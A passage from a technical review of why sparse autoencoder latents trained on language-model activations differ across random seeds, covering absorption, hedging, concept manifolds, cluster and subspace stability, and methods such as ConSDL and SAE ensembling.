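$$0.20\,\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

At $\theta = 0$ the error is 0.05, all of it from inputs where B is missing from the reconstruction. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when $\theta$ is about 13 degrees. The latent then contains 0.24 times as much of B as of A, which agrees well with the trained SAE, where the latent's cosine with B was about a quarter of its cosine with A. Squared error penalises one large mistake more than several small ones, so including some of B in the latent lowers the total error even though it makes the reconstruction of A slightly wrong.

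Hedging can occur even when neither feature implies the other. When B could also occur alone but was more likely to appear with A, the latent mixed in some of B unless the L1 penalty was strong. When B was less likely to appear with A, the latent learned A minus a little of B, and a stronger penalty didn't prevent this. An SAE with a latent for each feature recovered both features in each case. Making an SAE narrower to avoid absorption can therefore cause more hedging.

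To look for hedging in language model SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and a copy without the additions. If an old latent's decoder direction had included part of a feature that now had its own latent, it should lose that part. They measured how much the old decoder directions changed within the space spanned by the 64 new ones, compared with the space spanned by 64 random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, the change was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, but it was still above the random baseline at 65,536 latents.

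In a separate test, they added a single latent, which came to respond to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the largest component to it responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link such stylesheets. Hedging would predict this kind of relationship. The small scores in wide SAEs are harder to interpret, because random directions may be too lenient a baseline. Old latents may drift mostly in directions where activations vary a lot, and new latents probably tend to point in those directions too, so some overlap could occur without hedging.

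Hedging is also unlikely to explain most seed dependence. It is worst in narrow dictionaries, but Paulo and Belrose found that seeds agree more when dictionaries are narrower. In the example above, the best angle is the same for every run, so the hedged latent would be wrong in the same way each time. The seed could still influence which features get their own latents and which are mixed into others. BatchTopK SAEs hedge more than SAEs with an L1 penalty and are also less stable, which would fit with hedging causing instability, but the two differences may have separate causes.

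### Free choice of axes in a shared subspace

With absorption and hedging, training settles on latents that differ from the true features. There may also be many equally good dictionaries for the same data. For example, activations might be equally common in every direction within a plane in activation space. Two directions span the plane, but an SAE's strengths can't be negative, so it needs at least three latents to reach every point. One seed might place them at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300 degrees.

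Each latent in the first run is 60 degrees from two latents in the second run and 180 degrees from the remaining one. The cosines are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so nothing matches at a threshold of 0.7. Both sets nevertheless span the same plane and can reconstruct every point in it. For an activation of length 1 at 0 degrees, the first SAE fires one latent at strength 1. The second fires its latents at 60 and 300 degrees, also at strength 1:

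$$(0.5,\ 0.87) + (0.5,\ -0.87) = (1,\ 0).$$

For an activation at 60 degrees, the first SAE needs two latents and the second needs one. Averaged over all directions, the two SAEs are equally accurate and equally sparse, so neither has a lower loss.

A turn of 60 degrees is the worst case. A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows a difference of almost 46 degrees, so if the second set were turned by a random angle, its latents would match the first set about 76% of the time. With $n$ evenly spaced latents in each run, the nearest partner is never more than $180/n$ degrees away, so the lowest possible cosine is 0.71 for four latents and 0.90 for seven. In a plane, four or more evenly spaced latents would therefore always match at 0.7, even with randomly chosen axes. Subspaces with more dimensions leave more room for mismatches, because it takes many more latents to fill the gaps.

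Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether sharing a small subspace is enough to make features unstable. They made artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, of which 80 had ordinary directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features at strength 1. When they trained TopK SAEs from several seeds, the ordinary features reappeared almost every time, with latents close to the true directions. The features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, and their matched latents were less accurate. The same contrast appeared when they changed the size of the subspace and the number of active features.

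These features are hard to separate because several can be present at once. If all 100 are equally likely to occur, an activation contains 1.6 features from the plane on average. The sum of two such features is another point in the plane, and many other pairs of directions could have produced it. The SAEs did recover something about the plane as a whole, since the latents for this group occupied fewer dimensions than those for other groups, and the subspaces they spanned were more similar across seeds than random subspaces would be.

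But free choice of axes can't fully explain a figure as low as 0.25. If each SAE had placed just four well-spaced latents in the plane, nearly all of them would have had a match at 0.7, the threshold that Gerasimov and colleagues normally use. Some latents probably pointed partly out of the plane, bunched together or stopped firing. If so, the synthetic result reflects both free choice of axes and imperfect learning.

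The 20 features were still present in the data, and Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered them. They took activations where only one of the unstable latents fired, subtracted the contributions of all the other latents, and grouped the remainders into 20 clusters. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the SAE's own latents were. They offer this as a diagnostic for the toy model, not as a training method. It requires knowing the number of features in advance, and putting the recovered directions back into the SAE didn't improve its reconstruction.

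Gerasimov and colleagues present the model as a demonstration of one way instability can arise, not as proof that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way. They found that the unstable latents in GPT-2 share much of their subspace across seeds, but a shared subspace could contain either separate features or a continuous range of values.

### Concepts that form a curve or a surface

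Temperature can take any value along a scale, so it may not break down into separate features at all. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, propose that language models represent many such concepts as manifolds, by which they mean curved shapes with few dimensions. An activation is then a sum of points, with one point from the manifold of each concept that is present:

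$$h = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i.$$

Here $S$ is the small set of concepts present, $\mathcal{M}_i$ is the manifold of concept $i$, and the position of $m_i$ on that manifold gives the concept's value. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. The simplest curved case is a circle, which spans two dimensions even though one number, the angle, specifies a point on it.

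Bhalla and colleagues looked for these shapes in Llama 3.1 8B by giving it sentences that differed mainly in one value, such as the temperature outside. At layer 19, the activations for days of the week formed a circle, those for years a helix, and those for colours a curved surface organised by hue and lightness. When the researchers moved an activation in small steps from the average for one value to the average for the next, the model's predictions changed smoothly, for instance from Wednesday to Thursday.

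This is good evidence that position on the shape affects the output, but weaker evidence that days of the week form a continuous circle rather than seven separate points. A network's output would usually also change gradually along a path between two unrelated directions. A continuous shape is more convincing for temperatures and colours, which have values in between.

An SAE has only straight directions to work with, and Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which it can cover a curved shape:

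- In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space around the manifold. The same latents fire for every value, and only their strengths change.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold. Seven latents might cover the week, with one firing for each day.
- In dilution, several overlapping latents fire at each point, and the whole group is much larger than the number of dimensions requires.

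Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling, and many details of a tiling can depend on the random seed. One SAE could divide the temperature scale at 40, 60 and 80 degrees, and another at 50, 70 and 90, with equally good reconstructions. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that such equivalent tilings, along with equivalent choices of axes, explain part of the instability that others have reported. Paulo and Belrose had raised a similar possibility, that SAEs trained with different seeds might use different straight directions to approximate nonlinear features.

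To see when capture happens, Bhalla and colleagues made 48 artificial manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, and made each activation by adding together points from four of them. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on these activations. Small groups of latents reconstructed the manifolds best when about four latents fired per input. When fewer fired, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and when more fired, the SAE became increasingly redundant. Capturing four of these shapes completely would take about ten latents on average, so capture was probably incomplete even at the best setting.

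SAEs trained on Llama didn't capture its manifolds compactly. Across five SAE designs, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, the reconstruction of a manifold kept improving as the researchers included more latents, well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that these SAEs are in the dilution regime. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which fired every ten years, and others for the decade. For days of the week, different latents responded most strongly in different parts of the space around the circle that the days form.

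Bhalla and colleagues also used optimal transport to compare the latents of different SAEs. The SAEs were only weakly aligned in their decoder directions and in their activations on random text, but strongly aligned in their activations on points from a particular manifold. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the geometry is preserved even when the latents differ. Some of this agreement is expected, because any SAE that reconstructs the points accurately must preserve their arrangement. The comparison was also between different SAE designs, so attributing seed dependence to tiling would require retraining the same design from several seeds and checking whether the latents on these manifolds are especially unstable.

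Similarity between decoder directions was a poor guide to which latents cover the same manifold. In a small comparison with three latents from each of three manifolds, statistics on which latents fire together grouped them much better. One method that uses these statistics, an Ising model, estimates whether each pair of latents tends to fire together or to exclude each other after accounting for the other latents. Exclusion is informative because two latents that cover different stretches of a curve may never fire on the same input. Applied to a whole SAE, the method recovered the groups for temperature and colour and found a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still call this kind of grouping a workaround, because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

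### Are there discrete units to recover?

In the toy models of absorption and hedging, the experimenters put separate features into the data, and the SAE failed to give each one a clean latent. If absorption or hedging makes a latent unstable in a language model, a discrete feature may well exist, and a better SAE might find it. Splitting doesn't rule out discrete features either. "Starts with L" and "starts with lowercase l" may both be features of the model, in which case the difficulty in counting is choosing a level of detail.

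When latents vary between seeds but span the same subspace, the SAE may have missed discrete features, or there may be none to find. Gerasimov and colleagues built a plane that contained 20 discrete features. But if a model represents hue as a continuous circle, there are no true boundaries between latents to discover. Comparing seeds is not enough to tell these cases apart. The distribution of activations within the subspace would be more informative. Once the contributions of other features are removed, the activations should form clusters if the features are discrete, as they did in the synthetic data, and an unbroken curve or surface if the concept is continuous.

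A continuous range of values can still count as one concept. Most people would call temperature a single concept, however many latents an SAE uses to cover it. The latents for years suggest that a manifold can have discrete parts too, since the model may represent the last digit and the decade separately.

None of these experiments estimates how many of the unstable latents in a real SAE come from each cause. GPT-2's unstable latents for word beginnings such as "Tor" don't obviously belong to a smooth curve, but they do fit inside broader spelling features such as "starts with T", and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in spelling features. Absorption may therefore matter more for these latents than Paulo and Belrose's overall trends suggest. One could test this by checking whether, in runs without a "Tor" latent, the "starts with T" latent fires on words beginning with "Tor" instead.

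## Are groups of latents more stable than single ones?

Some groups of latents are more stable than single ones. When single latents don't reappear in a new training run, the subspace they span often does. Clusters of similar latents can also agree closely across runs, but averaging many directions would produce some of that agreement even if no single latent reappeared. The rewording tests showed that sets of active latents are no more stable than their members.

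### How researchers form groups

Clustering latents by their decoder directions takes the least compute. With k-means, the researcher chooses the number of clusters and the algorithm places that many centres at random. It then assigns each latent to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its latents, and repeats these two steps until little changes. Every latent ends up in a cluster, however isolated it is. HDBSCAN finds dense regions without a preset number of clusters and labels everything outside them as noise. On SAE dictionaries it often labels most latents as noise, so its clusters may be tidy but describe only a small part of the dictionary.

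Latents can also be grouped by how often they fire together, regardless of their directions. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of an SAE's roughly 16,000 latents fired within the same block of 256 tokens. They then divided the latents into groups so that pairs whose firing was strongly correlated across blocks tended to stay together. With two groups, one fired mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split into one for dialogue and short messages and another for long documents such as scientific papers.

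Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom used a stricter definition, counting two latents as firing together only if both fired on the same token. They then removed weak links between latents until no connected group had more than 200 members. One resulting cluster, from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, fires on the word "of" in expressions of quantity. One latent in it fires every time, while others distinguish "one of", "some of" and "all of". Quantities in between activate a mixture of these latents, so the group describes a scale, although the latents read separately respond to a few set phrases. On "many of", the "some of" latent is stronger than the "all of" latent, and on "almost all of" it is weaker.

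Clarke and colleagues found a similar cluster in a sparser SAE trained on the same layer, and another at layer 18. This suggests such clusters can recur, but the SAEs came from Gemma Scope, whose SAEs all started from one seed. Clusters also depend on dictionary width. As GPT-2 SAEs grew from 768 to 49,152 latents, clusters became smaller and a smaller share of latents belonged to any cluster.

Any set of latents spans a subspace, so a researcher can test, without any clustering, whether all the unstable latents in one run span the same subspace as those in another.

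### The subspace of the unstable latents

Gerasimov and colleagues did this with their 96 GPT-2 SAEs. They first measured how many dimensions a set of latents occupies. If one puts the decoder directions side by side in a matrix, its singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ measure how far the set extends along each of its main axes. The effective rank converts them into a number of dimensions:

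$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2. If one is three times the other, the effective rank is 1.75, because the set extends mostly along one axis.

A larger set of latents tends to have a higher effective rank, so the researchers compared samples of equal size. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, and the results were as follows:

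| Latents that matched in | Effective rank ÷ 768 | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| at most 1% of other runs | 0.59 | 451 |
| at most 5% | 0.65 | 498 |
| at least 95% | 0.81 | 621 |
| at least 99% | 0.80 | 617 |

Unstable latents are therefore more concentrated than stable ones. Since 768 random directions would also score about 0.80 by covering some axes more than others, the stable latents' score of 0.80 doesn't mean that they leave a fifth of the space empty. And 451 dimensions is still more than half the space, whereas the plane in the synthetic example has only two dimensions.

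To compare subspaces across runs, Gerasimov and colleagues took the $r$ most important axes of the unstable latents in run $a$. They then calculated how much of the squared length of the unstable latents in run $s$ lies within the subspace of those axes:

$$\text{EV}^{(a \to s)}(r) = \frac{\|P_r^{(a)} X^{(s)}\|^2}{\|X^{(s)}\|^2}.$$

Here $X^{(s)}$ holds the unstable directions of run $s$, and $P_r^{(a)}$ projects them onto the subspace from run $a$. On average over all pairs of runs, axes from a different run fitted a run's unstable directions almost as well as its own axes did. So a group of latents can occupy nearly the same subspace from run to run, even though hardly any of its members have a match in another run.

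The fit between runs is much more informative when $r$ is small, because a random subspace with $r$ dimensions would capture $r/768$ of the squared length on average. With 451 random axes, that is already 59%. The paper includes a random baseline for subspaces in its synthetic model but not for GPT-2. SAE latents in general may also tend to lie along directions in which activations vary a lot, in which case any large group from one run would fit any large group from another fairly well. One could check this by fitting the axes of the stable latents to the unstable ones. If they fitted equally well, the shared subspace would not be specific to unstable latents.

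Another test in the paper partly answers this objection. The researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions alone, then applied it to a different run. They scored it by F1, which is high only if the classifier finds most of the unstable latents and raises few false alarms. The score was about 0.73 for latents that matched in no other run and 0.67 for those that matched in at most 10% of runs. It was nearly as high on the new run, whereas labelling every latent as unstable would score only about 0.2. Unstable latents must therefore share some direction that distinguishes them from the rest, and this direction is much the same in every run.

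However, the classifier divides the space into two halves, neither of which is a small subspace. So there is good evidence that unstable latents come from a recognisable region that persists across seeds, but weaker evidence that this region is a separate, compact subspace.

### ConSDL, a method without an encoder

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, measured both single latents and clusters across seeds. They wanted to make dictionaries more consistent, and they suspected that the encoder was part of the problem. The strengths from a single encoder pass are often slightly wrong, and training then adjusts the decoder directions to suit them. Their method, ConSDL (consistent sparse dictionary learning), has no encoder. Each training step has three parts:

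1. For each activation $x$, an iterative solver, as in classical sparse dictionary learning, finds non-negative strengths $a$ that minimise $\tfrac12\|x - W_{\text{dec}}a - b_{\text{dec}}\|^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1$.
2. To undo the shrinkage from the L1 penalty, the method keeps the latents it has selected and recalculates their strengths without the penalty.
3. With the strengths fixed, training adjusts the decoder directions to improve the reconstruction. An extra penalty discourages latents that fire together from pointing in nearly the same direction.

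In the earlier two-dimensional example, the activation was $(3,4)$ and the third latent pointed along $(0.6, 0.8)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the first part gives the third latent a strength of 4.5 and the other two 0. The second part raises the 4.5 to 5, which reconstructs the activation exactly, whereas the plain ReLU encoder overshot.

Tests on artificial data with known features support the suspicion about encoders. The researchers took a trained TopK SAE that had found nearly all of 3,072 features and recalculated its latents' strengths one activation at a time, leaving the dictionary unchanged. The average correlation with the true strengths rose from 0.86 to 0.95. With 12,288 equally common features, TopK mostly failed, and its latents had an average cosine of only 0.18 with their matched features. Better strengths didn't help because the dictionary was wrong. ConSDL recovered the features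 almost perfectly in all 16 settings, which varied the number of features and how unequally common they were.

### Single latents in ConSDL

Choi and colleagues then trained ConSDL and six kinds of SAE on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and two language models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They used three widths from 3,072 to 12,288 latents, three levels of sparsity, and three seeds. The seed also changed the order of the training data, which earlier studies had often kept fixed. Averaged over all these settings, latents matched one to one across seeds agreed as follows:

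| Method | Decoder cosine | Correlation of activations |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| TopK | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| BatchTopK | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Matryoshka | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| MP-SAE | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| iSAE | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| ConSDL | 0.84 | 0.78 |

A Matryoshka SAE trains its dictionary so that the first latents can reconstruct the activation reasonably well without the rest. MP-SAE selects latents one at a time, each to reconstruct what the previous ones missed. iSAE allows negative strengths and discourages different combinations of latents from producing the same reconstruction.

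ConSDL's lead over MP-SAE is small for decoder directions and large for activations. The comparison slightly favours ConSDL, because the researchers chose ConSDL and ReLU settings near the target sparsity partly by how consistent the results were across seeds. They had no such choice with TopK, where the target sparsity fixes $k$. ConSDL is also slow to train, taking about ten times as long per token as a ReLU SAE at the largest width on Pythia.

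The experiments also show that a dictionary can look more reproducible if it contains many copies of latents that are easy to match. Without the penalty on similar latents, ConSDL's decoder cosine on CLIP was 0.85, compared with 0.78 with it, but 5,564 of its 12,288 latents were near-duplicates of others. When the researchers removed the duplicates, using a cosine cut-off of 0.6, the score fell to 0.78. Duplicates also matter for counting, because they add latents without adding concepts.

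### Clusters in ConSDL

Choi and colleagues also tested whether the larger structure of the dictionary was consistent between runs. They clustered the CLIP latents of one reference run by decoder direction, then assigned each latent from another run to the nearest cluster centre. They compared the cluster sizes in the two runs using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the clusters have the same order of size in both. The table below compares ConSDL with the Matryoshka SAE at the largest width, with about 128 latents active at a time.

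| Agreement across seeds | Matryoshka | ConSDL |
|---|---|---|
| Single latents: decoder cosine | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| Single latents: similarity of activations over 50,000 images | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| Clusters: rank correlation of sizes | 0.22 | 0.95 |

The Matryoshka dictionary's single latents agreed poorly across seeds, and so did its cluster sizes. ConSDL did well on both. If clusters were stable even when their members were not, the last row should have been high for both methods.

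In the ConSDL column, the 0.95 for clusters is a rank correlation and the 0.78 for latents is an average cosine. These are on different scales, so they don't show that clusters are more stable than latents. The cluster measure also doesn't depend on whether the same latents return. If one run has 40 latents in some region and the next run has 40 different ones there, the sizes match perfectly. And if all the clusters are about the same size, adding or removing a few latents can reorder them, so a low correlation might exaggerate how much has changed.

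The researchers' other measure compares the positions of the clusters. They clustered each run separately, paired the cluster centres one to one, and took the cosine between the paired centres. K-means starts from random positions, so two runs on the same dictionary can give somewhat different centres. The researchers therefore normalised the scores so that 1 means two training runs agree as well as two k-means runs on one dictionary. Averaged over all nine CLIP settings, ConSDL scored 1 with 192 latents per cluster, 0.96 with 48, 0.94 with 12, and 0.88 with 3. It scored higher than any other method at every cluster size, and its lead was greatest for small clusters.

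A cluster with one member is a single latent, and rerunning k-means could not move its centre. If the normalisation is a simple ratio, its score would be the average decoder cosine for single latents, which was 0.78 over the same nine settings. The scores would then fall steadily from the largest clusters to single latents, with no size at which the dictionary suddenly becomes reproducible.

A cluster of latents in one dictionary can correspond to a single latent in another. A ReLU latent for CLIP responded broadly to beer-related objects. Five ConSDL latents had cosines above 0.7 with it, but only about 0.5 with each other, and they responded to narrower things such as bottle necks, bubbles, and beer in a glass. At the usual threshold, all five match the ReLU latent but not each other. A comparison between single latents and clusters therefore also depends on how finely each method divides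 the same material.

### Why larger groups agree more

Cluster centres would agree better for larger clusters even if no latents recurred. Suppose that, in each of two runs, the latents in some region scatter independently around a common centre. Any two of them have a cosine of 0.3, whether they come from the same run or from different runs. No latent in one run has a match in the other at a threshold of 0.7. But if one averages $n$ latents from each run, the independent parts largely cancel out, and the cosine between the two averages is

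$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7/n}.$$

The right-hand column below gives the result for the cluster sizes that Choi and colleagues used, beside ConSDL's scores.

| Latents per cluster | ConSDL | Example with no recurring latents |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 48 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.30 |

ConSDL's latents clearly recur, and its scores for small clusters are well above those in the example. But for large clusters the two columns are almost the same, so a score near 1 there is very weak evidence that the latents themselves are reproducible. Normalising by repeated k-means doesn't remove this effect, because it corrects for the randomness of the clustering and not for the averaging.

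At the extreme, putting the whole dictionary into a single group would give a completely stable description of the model that contained no information about its concepts. Every run would have one group of the same size, and the runs would match perfectly on which latents belong together.

The same problem arises when comparing whole models. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines the hypothesis that models come to represent the world in the same way as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data. The paper compares activations rather than SAE latents, but the same reasoning applies. It calls one test of agreement stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. For example, a test of whether two models place inputs at identical distances is stronger than a test of whether they agree on which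 inputs are nearest to each other, because models with identical distances must have the same nearest neighbours, while models with the same nearest neighbours may still disagree on distances.

Likewise, two SAEs with identical latents also have identical subspaces, and the same clustering procedure will find the same clusters in both. But SAEs can have identical subspaces without having identical latents. When the tests require an exact match, groups must therefore pass at least as often as single latents, so finding that they pass more often is not a discovery. This guarantee is only approximate when the tests use thresholds and averages, which is why the Matryoshka clusters could do no better than their latents.

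Shi and colleagues also show that the result of a comparison depends on its scale. Earlier work had found that image and language models share fewer nearest neighbours when tested on more inputs. But if the test always uses ten neighbours per input, adding inputs brings those neighbours closer, so the test measures finer differences. When the researchers let the number of neighbours grow with the number of inputs, the overlap stayed close to constant in some of their tests, so the models had not become less alike. Similarly, an SAE comparison with clusters of 192 could appear to contradict one with clusters of 3, even though both describe the same two dictionaries.

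Gerasimov and colleagues cite work in which researchers found corresponding SAE latents in language models with different architectures. This supports the idea that models share some features, but the matches are between single latents, so they don't show that groups carry over better.

### Agreement beyond chance

To find out whether a grouping is truly reproducible, one needs to know how well unrelated groupings would agree. A simple measure called the Rand index takes every pair of latents and checks whether two groupings treat it the same way, by putting the two latents either together in both or apart in both. If both groupings divide the latents at random into $k$ equal groups, the expected share of agreeing pairs is about

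$$\frac{1}{k^2} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{k}\Big)^2.$$

This is 0.50 for two groups, 0.82 for ten and 0.98 for a hundred. With many small groups, most pairs are apart in both groupings, so even random groupings appear to agree almost perfectly. A chance-corrected score removes this:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\text{maximum} - \text{expected}}.$$

With ten groups, an observed agreement of 0.91 becomes $(0.91-0.82)/(1-0.82) = 0.5$, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If everything is in one group, the observed, expected and maximum agreement are all 1, so the formula gives zero divided by zero and the perfect agreement does not count as evidence of stability.

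Li, Michaud and colleagues used adjusted mutual information, a chance-corrected score of this kind, to compare groups based on joint firing with groups based on decoder directions. They repeated the comparison after shuffling the labels of one grouping, which keeps the group sizes but makes membership random. The real agreement was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled results. They also predicted each latent's joint-firing group from its decoder direction, which worked far better with the real directions than with random ones.

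This is strong evidence that latents that fire in the same documents also tend to point in similar directions. The two groupings may still agree only slightly, because with thousands of latents even a slight tendency can be many standard deviations above chance. The result also doesn't test stability, since both groupings came from the same SAE. But the same procedure would work across seeds if researchers first matched the latents between runs or assigned both runs' latents to a common set of cluster centres.

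In one experiment with ConSDL, Choi and colleagues compared three seeds without matching latents. For each seed, they divided an image into ten regions by grouping patches that activated similar latents with similar strengths. The adjusted Rand index between seeds was 0.97 to 0.98, and each run separated the animals from their handler and from the fence and background. For a 96-token passage in Pythia-160M, the index was 0.65 to 0.83. The groupings were therefore much more similar across seeds than expected by chance. But the experiment covered only one image and one passage, and it grouped patches or tokens, not latents.

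We need a baseline from an untrained network to tell whether a reproducible group has anything to do with what the model has learned, because we can't tell this by shuffling labels. Even a network with random weights gives the same token a similar activation each time it appears, so SAEs trained on it might produce reproducible clusters for common words. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights and found few stable latents, but they published results only for single latents in that network. If its clusters or subspaces were as reproducible as those of the trained model, group stability would be a poor sign of learned concepts.

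The baselines differ so much that the results for different kinds of group are hard to compare:

| Study | Groups | What changed | Comparison for the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Subspaces | Seed | Random subspaces, in synthetic data only |
| Choi and colleagues | Clusters by direction | Seed and data order | Repeated k-means on one dictionary |
| Li, Michaud and colleagues | Clusters by joint firing | Nothing (one SAE) | Shuffled labels and random directions |
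| Clarke and colleagues | Clusters by joint firing | Width and sparsity | Joint firing expected if latents were independent |

### Groups on new text

One can also test a group on new text without retraining the SAE. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of latents that correspond to nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in Llama 3 8B. They trained a classifier for each category and ranked the latents by how much they helped to identify that category. They then took the fewest top-ranked latents needed for 95% of the category's tokens to activate at least one of them.

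No single latent corresponded neatly to a part of speech. The groups remained stable on text the researchers had not used to choose them, though groups for related categories overlapped. The latents in a group only need to cover the category together, so one can respond to some nouns and another to others. Unlike the members of a cluster, they don't need to have similar directions or fire together.

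Such a group counts as active when any one member fires, so it is bound to be steadier than most of its members. If 29 latents each fired on a random 10% of tokens, at least one would fire on 95% of all tokens, whatever their part of speech. Coverage on new text is therefore informative only if the group rarely fires on other categories. Bondielli and colleagues checked this by measuring how often each group fired on tokens from every other category. They also replaced some or all of the chosen latents with random ones to see whether a classifier could still identify parts of speech. This provides a random-grouping baseline for usefulness but not for stability.

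Their test used one trained SAE, so it can't show whether a new run would produce the same groups. Gerasimov et al. and Choi et al. compared single latents and groups across runs, but neither tested whether the groups remain stable with a new sample of training data or paraphrased inputs. It is still an open question whether a subspace or cluster that reappears across runs also responds consistently when the wording changes.

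## Can training make single latents stable?

When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced TopK with ReLU in their GPT-2 experiments, nearly all of the unstable latents disappeared, even though the language model was the same. The training method must therefore cause much of the instability. Paulo and Belrose attribute it to the SAE's loss, which has many local optima, meaning dictionaries that no small adjustment improves. Training can stop at different optima depending on the seed.

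If one of these dictionaries is better than the rest, a better training method might find it every time. But if several are equally good, a method can make every run pick the same one only by adding an arbitrary rule for choosing, much as we measure longitude from Greenwich by convention. So getting the same dictionary every time is not enough to show that the model has a fixed list of features.

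### Constraining the dictionary

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposes tying the decoder directions to archetypes, which are reference points derived from the training data, so that the starting weights have less influence on where the directions end up. Fel and colleagues tested the method on image models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on activations from text and could not get competitive reconstruction. Song and colleagues also suspect that the constraint reduces the dictionary's ability to represent the data. An activation is usually a sum of several features, so a direction tied to the data need not be close to any one of them.

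In *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) order the latents and train nested groups of them, each starting with the first latent, to reconstruct the activation without the rest. Gerasimov and colleagues say this improves consistency by limiting how freely the latents can be shuffled.

Ordering can also settle the choice of axes, though not always correctly. Suppose features A and B have directions at right angles and strength 1. A third of inputs contain only A, a third only B, and a third both. If the first latent has to reconstruct these inputs alone and points at an angle $\theta$ from A towards B, its average squared error is

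$$\tfrac13\sin^2\theta + \tfrac13\cos^2\theta + \tfrac13(1-\sin 2\theta) = \tfrac23 - \tfrac13\sin 2\theta.$$

The only minimum is at 45 degrees, exactly halfway between the two features, so every training run would find the same direction. The requirement on longer sequences of latents works against this, so a trained SAE might not reach 45 degrees.

Related designs have had mixed results. HierarchicalTopK, which has to work at several levels of sparsity, had fewer unstable latents than TopK in GPT-2 but reconstructed slightly less well. Matryoshka SAEs, which also order their latents, had the least similar decoder directions across seeds in Choi and colleagues' comparison.

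Other researchers have changed the firing rates, the data or the training procedure. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, give groups of latents different target firing rates and adjust the encoder biases to meet them. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, train on text that the language model wrote, because outside text can contain material unlike what the model learned from. They report better agreement between seeds. Marks and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs together and pushed them to align. Song and colleagues object that this treats the effect and not the cause. Because the two SAEs were trained to align, their agreement is also no longer independent evidence that either is right.

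### Changing which errors count

Gerasimov and colleagues tried changing the reconstruction error itself. Unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction, so they may lie in directions where activations vary little and ordinary squared error does little to pin them down. Writing $r$ for the reconstruction error $\hat h - h$ and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the activations, they trained TopK SAEs to minimise

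$$r^\top(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-\alpha}\,r, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

where $\lambda$ limits how much weight the directions with the least variation can get. At $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary squared error. Suppose the variance is 100 along one axis and 1 along another, and ignore $\lambda$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, an error along the second axis counts ten times as much as an equally long error along the first, and at $\alpha = 1$ it counts 100 times as much.

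Raising $\alpha$ could reduce the share of unstable latents, but it made explained variance substantially worse. Some loss was inevitable, because explained variance still weights errors equally in every direction. By choosing the weights, the researcher also decides which errors matter, and a different choice yields a different dictionary.

### Pooling several runs

Researchers can also leave the training method alone and combine the SAEs it produces. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) uses two standard techniques, bagging and boosting. Bagging trains SAEs from different seeds and puts all their latents into one dictionary. Boosting trains each new SAE on the errors of the earlier ones.

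A bagged dictionary misses less than a dictionary from a single run. If a latent has a reappearance probability of 0.6, there is a 99% chance that at least one of five runs contains a match, because $1 - 0.4^5 \approx 0.99$. For a latent with a probability of 0.05, the chance is only 23%. A latent that appears in every run is in the bagged dictionary five times, so the total is a poor estimate of how many different latents there are.

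Gerasimov and colleagues remove the duplicates and keep the latents that recur most. Their procedure has three steps:

1. They go through the latents of all the source SAEs in order and add one to the pool only if its decoder direction has a cosine below 0.7 with every latent already there.
2. They estimate how often each pooled latent reappears among the source SAEs.
3. They start a new SAE from the 16,384 latents with the highest reappearance probabilities and train it for about 2 million tokens, a five-hundredth of the usual length.

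After this brief training, the new SAE had almost the same explained variance as an ordinary one. A modest number of source SAEs was enough for stable latents to make up most of the new SAE. An SAE built from the least probable latents reconstructed worse than one that started from random weights and trained equally long. An SAE built from latents picked at random from the pool came close to the ordinary one, although the paper describes it as equal in one place and somewhat worse in another.

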